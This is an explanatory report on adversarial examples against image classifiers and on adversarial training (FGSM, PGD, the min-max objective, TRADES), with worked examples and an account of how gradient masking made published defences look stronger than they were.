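# Adversarial training and the gap between human and machine vision

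## What are adversarial examples, and why did they suggest that machines do not see as people do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, a person can't tell an altered photograph from the original, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Adversarial training, the practice of training a model on such inputs with their correct labels, has become one of the main defences. However, the US standards institute NIST (2025) still lists the problem as a challenge that needs more research, in a field where stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

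### Classifiers, losses and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one label from a fixed set, such as the ten digits. The classifiers in this report are nearly all neural networks, which are chains of simple functions called layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights and then applies a non-linear step. The last layer gives a probability for every label, and the network returns the most probable one.

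*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains that a training program adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network is on images whose labels are known. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats this over many images.

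The same calculus also gives a slope for every pixel, and an attacker can use those. MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, put the two problems side by side. With θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image:

- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y);
- attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ, from a set of permitted changes, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

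This research often uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures in ten classes, each stored as 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, some as narrow as a single breed of dog.

### How large a change, and who is attacking

The change δ is called the perturbation, and the largest size an attacker may give it is the perturbation budget, written ε. A norm measures that size by turning the list of changes into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, however many values change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

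A common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to rescale these values to between 0 and 1. Under this budget, a stored value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. The red, green and blue values of every pixel can all shift this far at once. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image do, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Turning a single white pixel black is a change of almost the same ℓ2 length, but it far exceeds the ℓ∞ budget, so the choice of norm determines which changes count as small.

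A budget is one part of a threat model. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, use "threat model" for the conditions under which a defence has to work: what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST explains that the case is studied to find out how a system performs against the worst adversary.

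Researchers report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model gets 90 of 100 test images right, and 50 right after an attack, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might make the model misclassify more images.

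### The discovery in 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces early instances to 1988, and to 2004, when researchers defeated the linear classifiers used in spam filters. But Serban and colleagues point out that a spammer can rewrite as much of a message as necessary. Later attacks drew attention because they required only small changes to the input. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently found a method based on gradients. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples".

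Szegedy's group assumed that a network that generalises well should give the same answer for a training image and for any image very close to it, because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. They tested this by posing an optimisation problem, which was to find, for an image x and a wrong label l, the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the classifier label x + r as l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

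Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they instead minimised the sum c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The c|r| term penalises large changes, and the loss term shrinks as the network's output gets closer to the wrong label l. They used a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, and searched over the constant c for a small change that produced the label l.

The researchers found small changes that made every network they studied misclassify every image they tried. One of the networks was AlexNet, whose record result in 2012 set off the rise of deep learning in computer vision. It labelled all of a varied set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

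For one small network trained on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 caused errors on every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none. When they raised the noise to 1.0, people could hardly read the digits, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. This is probably the plainest sign in the paper that different things are difficult for networks and for people, because the network got every adversarial image wrong even though those images were far less distorted.

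The same images also fooled other networks, though less uniformly than later summaries suggest. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial images made for a network trained on one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to size 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The effect was weak at the original size, but it carried over to a network that had learned from entirely different examples, which rules out an accident of one training run.

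They had already tried the obvious remedy of training a small network on adversarial examples, mixing a continually refreshed pool of them into its training data. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with the usual penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. The error improved only when they also made adversarial examples for the inner layers. They were aiming for better accuracy on normal digits, and gave no figure for how well the retrained network withstood a new attack. Each example also took a lot of computation to optimise, which made the approach impractical for large networks.

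### The argument from human perception

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that something was wrong with how these models represent images. They began with the limited precision of digital images, which typically store 8 bits per value and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. If every element of a perturbation is smaller than this, the sensor could not have recorded it, so in their view it is not rational for a classifier to respond differently to the altered image.

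Their example is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with a probability of 57.7%. After the image was perturbed by about the smallest step an 8-bit encoding can represent, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3%. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post on common misconceptions, that the change affected the more precise 32-bit numbers fed to the network but was too small to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. The two printed pandas are therefore in effect the same picture.

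The sensor argument is rigorous, but it does not apply to changes larger than 1/255, and a budget of 8/255 is eight times that. The MNIST experiments in the same paper used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, so the justification there had to come from human readers. MNIST images are nearly black and white, with each pixel meaning roughly "ink" or "no ink", and Goodfellow and colleagues observed that people read the altered digits without difficulty. A maxout network, a strong type of network at the time, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report a reading test, which was hardly necessary for smudged digits, but appealing to human readers without one is less secure for photographs with changes near the limit of what people can see.

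They also questioned a common practice in computer vision. Researchers had been using the numbers inside a convolutional network, its features, to describe pictures, and taking the straight-line distance between two such descriptions as an estimate of how different the pictures look to a person. The estimate fails badly if two pictures that nobody can tell apart correspond to completely different classes in the network's representation. One could answer that it fails only for pairs somebody went looking for, and may still hold for ordinary photographs.

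Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the learning algorithms had built a "Potemkin village", a false front named after the sham settlements supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great on her travels. Test images come from the same source as training images, so a classifier can score well on them without having learned the concepts that make a panda a panda. Inputs of a kind that rarely occurs naturally reveal that it hasn't learned them.

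Mądry and colleagues thought that vulnerability to adversarial examples should surprise no one, because standard training minimises the average loss over a distribution of images, and that objective includes no adversary. Goodfellow and colleagues called the criticism of deep networks over this vulnerability "somewhat misguided", since a network with enough hidden units can in principle represent a function that resists small perturbations, provided that the training procedure requires one. Separately, they attributed the weakness to networks responding too linearly. Adversarial examples are therefore much more a reason to doubt that good test scores show human-like understanding than a reason to reject neural networks as such.

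### A standard borrowed from people, a method borrowed from optimisation

The argument used human vision to decide which changes to an image should not matter. Human vision also determined the correct label for every altered image, because the label a person would give the original carries over to the copy. It also gave reason to think the problem could be solved. Goodfellow wrote of adversarial examples that people "are not confused by them, and that should be our goal".

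The algorithm for adversarial training did not come from the study of human vision. Mądry and colleagues place it within robust optimisation, an established field of mathematics concerned with finding solutions that hold up in the worst permitted case. Szegedy and colleagues had compared their earlier version to hard-negative mining, in which engineers retrain a vision system with extra weight on the examples it gets wrong. Neither idea depends on how the eye or the visual cortex works.

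Using human perception as a standard is thus separate from reproducing its mechanism, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other. A network meets the standard if its answers stay correct within the budget ε, however it computes them. The standard is also only a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". People still recognise a photograph tilted by a few degrees, although the tilt changes many pixel values by much more than 8/255. High robust accuracy means that a model's answers match people's for one family of harmless changes, and only experiments can show whether the model resembles people in other ways.

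The standard rested on the belief that people are immune to adversarial examples, which nobody had properly checked. Goodfellow inferred it from the way adversarial examples carry over between models. If brains made the same kind of mistakes, the images that fool networks would be optical illusions for us, and they plainly are not. This inference is reasonable for large effects but weak for small ones, because some of the images in the 2013 experiments barely carried over from one digit network to another.

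In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar, Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that there had been "no thorough empirical investigation" of whether adversarial examples can fool people. They also warned against definitions that require an adversarial example to be invisible, or to be an image on which the model departs from human judgement, because under either one nobody could make an adversarial example for a human. In their view, proof that the brain resists such images would show that a similar defence is possible for machines. Proof that it does not might be a reason to stop pursuing robust models and instead design systems that stay secure even when the models in them make mistakes.

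## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. Before each update, the training program alters a batch of images to raise the current network's loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels. The method became practical in 2014 with an attack that needed much less computation than the one Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. However, the new attack turned out to be too weak to train on at the perturbation sizes researchers cared about.

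### The fast gradient sign method

The cheap attack came from Goodfellow and colleagues, who called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It makes an adversarial example x′ in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each slope in it with +1 or −1. Every value therefore moves by exactly ε, however small its slope, up if that raises the loss and down if not. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so moving an unimportant pixel less would not let the attacker move another pixel more.

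FGSM would find the worst perturbation in the budget if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. A network's loss is curved, so FGSM only approximates the worst perturbation, and the approximation tends to get worse as ε grows. FGSM takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss:

½ · loss(θ, x, y) + ½ · loss(θ, x′, y)

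The even split was the researchers' first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not tune it. The program recomputed x′ from the current weights at every step, so the network always trained on attacks against its current version.

On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, this cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, for a network of the original size, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs. But when the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

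Training on random noise gave much less protection than training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on digits in which every pixel had randomly gained or lost ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. With noise spread evenly between −ε and ε, the error was 90.4%, no better than with no defence. Random changes do little because they mostly cancel out. In a linear model with 784 pixels and weights of equal size, FGSM makes every pixel shift the output by the same amount in the same direction, so the total is 784 times the shift from one pixel. With random signs, the total is typically only about 28 times that shift, 28 being the square root of 784. Even a very large set of noisy digits could therefore contain none nearly as hard to classify as an adversarial example.

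The 17.9% figure describes resistance to the same attack that the network had trained on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked what happens under a stronger one. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and measured its accuracy at a budget of 8/255, using both FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack of many small steps:

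| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples did better on attacked images than on clean ones, which is suspicious. FGSM computes a narrow range of perturbations from the correct label, so a network can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of resisting it. Researchers call this label leaking. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to be a reasonable attack to train on, but a budget of 8/255 was too large.

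### The min-max objective

Rather than choose an attack and train against it, Mądry and colleagues first wrote down what a robust network would have to achieve:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. The trainer's problem now contains the attacker's, shown in the brackets. Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of objective in robust optimisation back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published a study of decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Unlike the 2014 objective, this one has no separate term for clean images. It doesn't strictly need one, because S includes "no change", so the clean loss can never exceed the worst-case loss.

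This objective is attractive because a low value provides a guarantee. With the usual loss, a value below about 0.69 means that the network gives the correct label a probability above one half. So if the maximum loss for an image is below 0.69, no permitted perturbation can change the network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

In practice, nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Gowal, Qin and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats adversarial training as an approximation. Its quality depends on the strength of the training attack, the number of restarts, the shape of the permitted set and the capacity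 of the model.

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) raised another problem, this one with the loss itself. An attacker wants a wrong label, but the attack maximises the loss, which is only a proxy for that. Suppose perturbation A gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each, while perturbation B gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55. A has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), so the attack will produce A, even though only B produces a wrong label. Robey and colleagues showed that using this proxy voids the guarantee, and they proposed that attacker and trainer optimise different quantities. Networks trained this way were about as robust as those from ordinary adversarial training, so the flaw seems to affect what can be proved more than how the networks perform.

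### Projected gradient descent and one training iteration

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD, which repeats a small version of the FGSM step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π stands for projection, which means moving to the nearest point of the permitted set. For an ℓ∞ budget this is simple. If a pixel value started at 100 with a budget of 8 and has drifted to 109, projection returns it to 108. The program computes the slopes afresh after every step, so PGD can follow a curved loss, while FGSM relies entirely on the slopes at the original image. (PGD climbs the loss despite the "descent" in its name, which refers to the negative of the loss.)

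One iteration of training then goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of images with their labels, often 128 of them.
2. For each image, it picks a random starting point within the budget.
3. It holds the weights fixed and takes k PGD steps, projecting after each.
4. It computes the loss on the resulting images with their original labels, and moves the weights one step against the gradient of that loss.

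The program then discards the altered images. When the same photograph comes up again, the program attacks it from a new random start, using the model's new weights. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within a batch.

For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255, and for MNIST 40 steps of 0.01. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255. They warn that fewer than seven often leads to gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist, and they found no significant improvement from using more than ten. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still trains with ten steps of 2/255 from a random start, at a budget of 8/255, and keeps whichever image along the path had the highest loss. Ten such steps add up to 20/255, which is enough to reach either end of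 the permitted 16/255 range from any starting point. The extra steps make training several times slower.

### A worked example with two features

A logistic regression model with two inputs is enough to show the whole procedure. The model computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

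With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the example x = (0.5, 0.4) with label +1 has a margin of 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The model classifies it correctly, with a probability of about 0.65 for the correct label and a loss of 0.44.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lowers the first feature to 0.2, because its weight is positive, and raises the second to 0.7, because its weight is negative. At (0.2, 0.7) the margin is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the model is wrong, and the loss is 0.85. In general, the attack reduces the margin by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), which is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 here.

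FGSM reaches this point in one step. The slopes of a linear score have the same signs everywhere, so FGSM is exact for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. PGD takes five steps of size 0.1 from a random start at (0.6, 0.2). The first four lead to (0.2, 0.6). The fifth would lead to (0.1, 0.7), which is outside the budget, so projection brings the first feature back to 0.2, giving (0.2, 0.7).

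Next comes the weight update, with a learning rate of 1 and b left alone. For this loss, a gradient step on an example with label +1 adds the example to w, multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At (0.2, 0.7) that probability is 0.574, so the step adds (0.115, 0.402). Here is the result, next to that of an ordinary training step on the clean point:

| | Weights | Clean margin | Worst-case margin |
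|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (2, −1) | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| After a step on the clean point (0.5, 0.4) | (2.177, −0.858) | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| After a step on the worst point (0.2, 0.7) | (2.115, −0.598) | 0.82 | 0.004 |

After one adversarial step, the model narrowly withstands every perturbation in the budget, whereas after the clean step it still fails against some of them. The clean step slightly increased the total size of the weights, so the attacker can reduce the margin by as much as 0.91. The adversarial step mostly shrank the weight on the second feature, which limits the reduction to 0.81.

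The comparison overstates the benefit of adversarial training a little, because the loss was higher at the worst point and the step there was almost twice as long. Direction matters as well as length, since a clean step of the same length would still have left the worst-case margin at about −0.05. The weights also had only one example to fit. On real data, a step that protects one image may harm the classification of another.

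For a linear model, the worst-case loss has an exact formula, ln(1 + e^(−margin + ε‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Feng and Paudice (2026) proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that gradient descent on this loss, at any constant step size, turns the weights towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin. The proof assumes that some linear classifier correctly classifies every permitted version of every example. Ordinary training instead turns the weights towards the direction with the largest clean margin.

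In the example above, ordinary training would eventually give the two features weights in the ratio 5 to 4, matching their values of 0.5 and 0.4. Adversarial training would give them weights in the ratio 2 to 1, because the attacker can take 0.3 off each feature, leaving 0.2 and 0.1. A feature with a value below 0.3 would get no weight, since the attacker could reverse it. Reaching these weights can take a very long time. Feng and Paudice also showed that, for any budget and any number of steps, there are data on which the worst-case loss remains well above its minimum.

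The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the penalty on large weights that engineers often add to a loss. But it is inside the exponential, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a wide margin, while the effect of an ordinary penalty never fades. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied an ordinary penalty to the first layer of their MNIST network, a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%, whereas adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

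### Why the gradient at the worst point is the one to follow

In step 4 of the iteration, the program treats the perturbation as a constant, but an attacker would choose a different perturbation if the weights changed. It is therefore not obvious that a step based on the resulting gradient will reduce the worst-case loss.

In the two-feature model, a training step on the worst point is exactly a step on the worst-case margin. That margin is w·x − ε‖w‖₁, and its slopes with respect to the weights are x − ε · sign(w) = (0.2, 0.7), which is the worst point itself.

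Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, extends this to other smooth functions. If a single perturbation δ* maximises the loss, then the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. A small change in the weights may also shift the best perturbation slightly, but so close to the maximum this shift barely changes the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights contributes to the gradient.

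Neural networks trained with PGD do not meet the theorem's conditions, because common layers put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only approximate, local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. They also noted that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the step still helps against an attacker confined to that set. In their training runs, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

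A training step on a worst-case perturbation can raise the worst-case loss, contrary to a corollary that Mądry and colleagues stated as part of that argument. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which this happens however small the learning rate. It can happen when several perturbations tie for the worst, because a step that lowers the loss at one may raise it at another. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a different failure that an inaccurate attack can cause. If the attack finds a poor inner solution, the gradient there can be zero, and then training cannot proceed.

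Latorre and colleagues designed a corrected step, which improved robustness faster than PGD early in training on CIFAR-10. But plain PGD training gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and they report that current theory cannot explain why. Practical results therefore support the usual update more than the theorem does.

### How close PGD comes to the worst case

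Adversarial training depends on PGD finding perturbations nearly as bad as the worst one. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD only climbs uphill, so it might get stuck on a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images.

Two attacks typically ended about as far apart as two random points in the permitted set, and the angles between their end points were close to 90 degrees. Yet the final losses for each image were very similar, and none of the 100,000 runs found a loss far above the rest. This was true for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, although the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses.

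If almost every peak is about equally high, it hardly matters which one the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would therefore withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods would rarely find.

The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 45.8% under their strongest attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the AutoAttack test, used a more refined attack that lowered the accuracy only to 44.28%. The conjecture may not hold for every defence, because the 100,000 restarts tested only a few images and networks.

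### The 2017 results, and why capacity matters

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts per image. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy was 87.3% and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.8%. Accuracy under attack was higher, at 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10, when the attacker couldn't see the weights and had to attack an independently trained copy instead. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

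The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, yet the MNIST network still did far better. Its weights partly explain why. The first layer had 32 filters, but adversarial training had left only three in use, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer effectively passed on three copies of the digit with every value below some threshold set to zero. Adding 0.3 to a black background pixel has no effect if the result is still below the threshold. This suits images that are nearly black and white, but it would probably do little for colour photographs. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled it on every test image.

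They also found that a network needs to be larger to be robust than to be accurate on ordinary images. Ordinary training only requires a network to separate the training images of different classes, but a robust network must separate the whole box of permitted perturbations around each image from the boxes around images of other classes. The boundary may have to bend much more to do this. For example, a straight line that divides two groups of points can easily cut through the boxes around them.

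Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST by starting with a very small network, whose first two layers had two and four filters, and repeatedly doubling its size. The small networks could learn to read digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss fell. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3% on clean images and from 43.7% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Size alone was a poor defence, since the same wide network with ordinary training scored only 3.5% under that attack. Gowal and colleagues later confirmed the benefit of size in controlled tests and found that, for a similar number of weights, deeper networks can do better than wider ones.

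### TRADES

With the min-max objective, the trainer can't directly choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a loss with an adjustable parameter that controls this trade-off.

Robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, has two parts. The natural error is the share that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of images that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where a permitted perturbation can push them across. If a model has a clean accuracy of 90% and a true robust accuracy of 50%, its natural error is 10% and its boundary error is 40%.

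Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues imagined a line from 0 to 1 divided into segments of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows this pattern is always right on clean inputs, but every point is within ε of a segment with the opposite label, so an attacker can always change its answer and its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right only half the time, but no attacker can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is 50%.

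TRADES has one term for each kind of error:

loss(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero if they are the same. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer throughout the permitted set, whether or not that answer is correct, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images.

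Before its update, the two-feature model has a clean loss of 0.44. The perturbation that changes the output most is again (0.2, 0.7), which lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.65 to 0.43 and gives a divergence of about 0.098. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.44 + 6 × 0.098, or about 1.03.

The training loop barely changes, except that PGD now increases the divergence instead of the ordinary loss. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the original image, so the slopes there are also zero and an attack that started there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to the image before the first step.

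The weight β sets the exchange rate between clean and robust accuracy. With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured the following under 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it further to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, an easier task, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

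With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. That gap of nearly ten points exaggerates the contribution of the loss. Gowal and colleagues later trained both methods with the same network, data and early-stopping rule, and attacked the results more strongly. TRADES scored 51.91% and plain adversarial training 50.80%, while clean accuracy was 82.74% for TRADES and 84.85% for plain training. The 1.1-point advantage was small, though larger than the variation of about 0.2 points between repeated runs of plain training. When Gowal and colleagues raised the budget used in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255, plain training reached 51.81%, almost matching TRADES. Some of the benefit of TRADES on CIFAR-10 thus came from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy, which a trainer can also do in other ways.

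Later recipes nevertheless use TRADES, because the gain is fairly dependable and β makes the balance easy to adjust. When Gowal and colleagues added unlabelled photographs to the training data, TRADES was again ahead, by 59.45% to 58.41%, and they adopted it for their final models. TRADES also suits unlabelled data because its divergence term needs no labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses TRADES with β = 5 and ten PGD steps, on training sets made largely of synthetic images. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, sets β to 6 for its TRADES baseline, following the original recommendation for CIFAR-10.

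Researchers now also use TRADES as a baseline for new losses. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports an alternative that improved on both its robust and its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, a large network gained 1.12 points of robust accuracy and 2.54 points of clean accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the gains were 0.29 and 0.95 points.

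## How can anyone tell whether a defence works?

Every robust accuracy in the last section is only an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the model on images where the tested attack failed. Trying every permitted image is infeasible, because a budget of 8/255 allows 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, or about 10^3,780 combinations.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. They therefore ask for defences to be tested with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works, and limited only by the threat model. Surviving older attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, since a real attacker would adapt to it. If the designers then change the defence, the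 tester has to design a new attack.

A defence can work much less well when the attacker knows about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression and added random noise as simple ways to clean up images of web-shop pages before an AI agent reads them. Accuracy was about 40% with either defence when the attacker did not know about it, but only 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise when the attacker did. The margins of error are wide, but the ranges for the two kinds of attacker do not overlap.

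### Gradient masking

Gradient masking stops attacks by spoiling the gradient they follow, without removing a single adversarial example.

Suppose the two-feature model from the last section rounds each feature to one decimal place before computing its score. The score then changes only in jumps, so every slope at (0.5, 0.4) is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. But (0.2, 0.7) is still within the budget, and the model still misclassifies it. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the slopes and will find that point in one step.

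Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of masking, with a way around each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step like rounding or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. The attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing slopes, but keeps the real step when computing the network's answer.
- Random gradients arise when the defence randomly alters the image or the network, so that the slopes from one run are a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the slopes over many runs.
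- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, each of which rescales the slopes. Fifty stages that each halve a slope leave less than a trillionth of it. The attacker can rewrite the search in terms of other variables, so that the slopes no longer have to pass through the chain.

Gradient masking often produces results that should be impossible. PGD, a many-step attack, can do everything the one-step FGSM can, so if FGSM succeeds more often, PGD is probably getting stuck. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so black-box attacks should not succeed more often. If an attacker can change an image without limit, they can replace it with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero. Athalye and colleagues list two more warning signs: attacks that barely improve when much larger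 changes are allowed, and random guessing that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

These signs can expose a bad test, but a test that shows none of them may still be flawed. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had started to treat checking for the five signs as sufficient, especially for defences that inject noise into the network. They warned that the list does not cover every case of masking.

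### Nine defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of these defences had argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the threat models that the designers themselves had chosen. These are some of the results:

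| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy on re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of five input transformations | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

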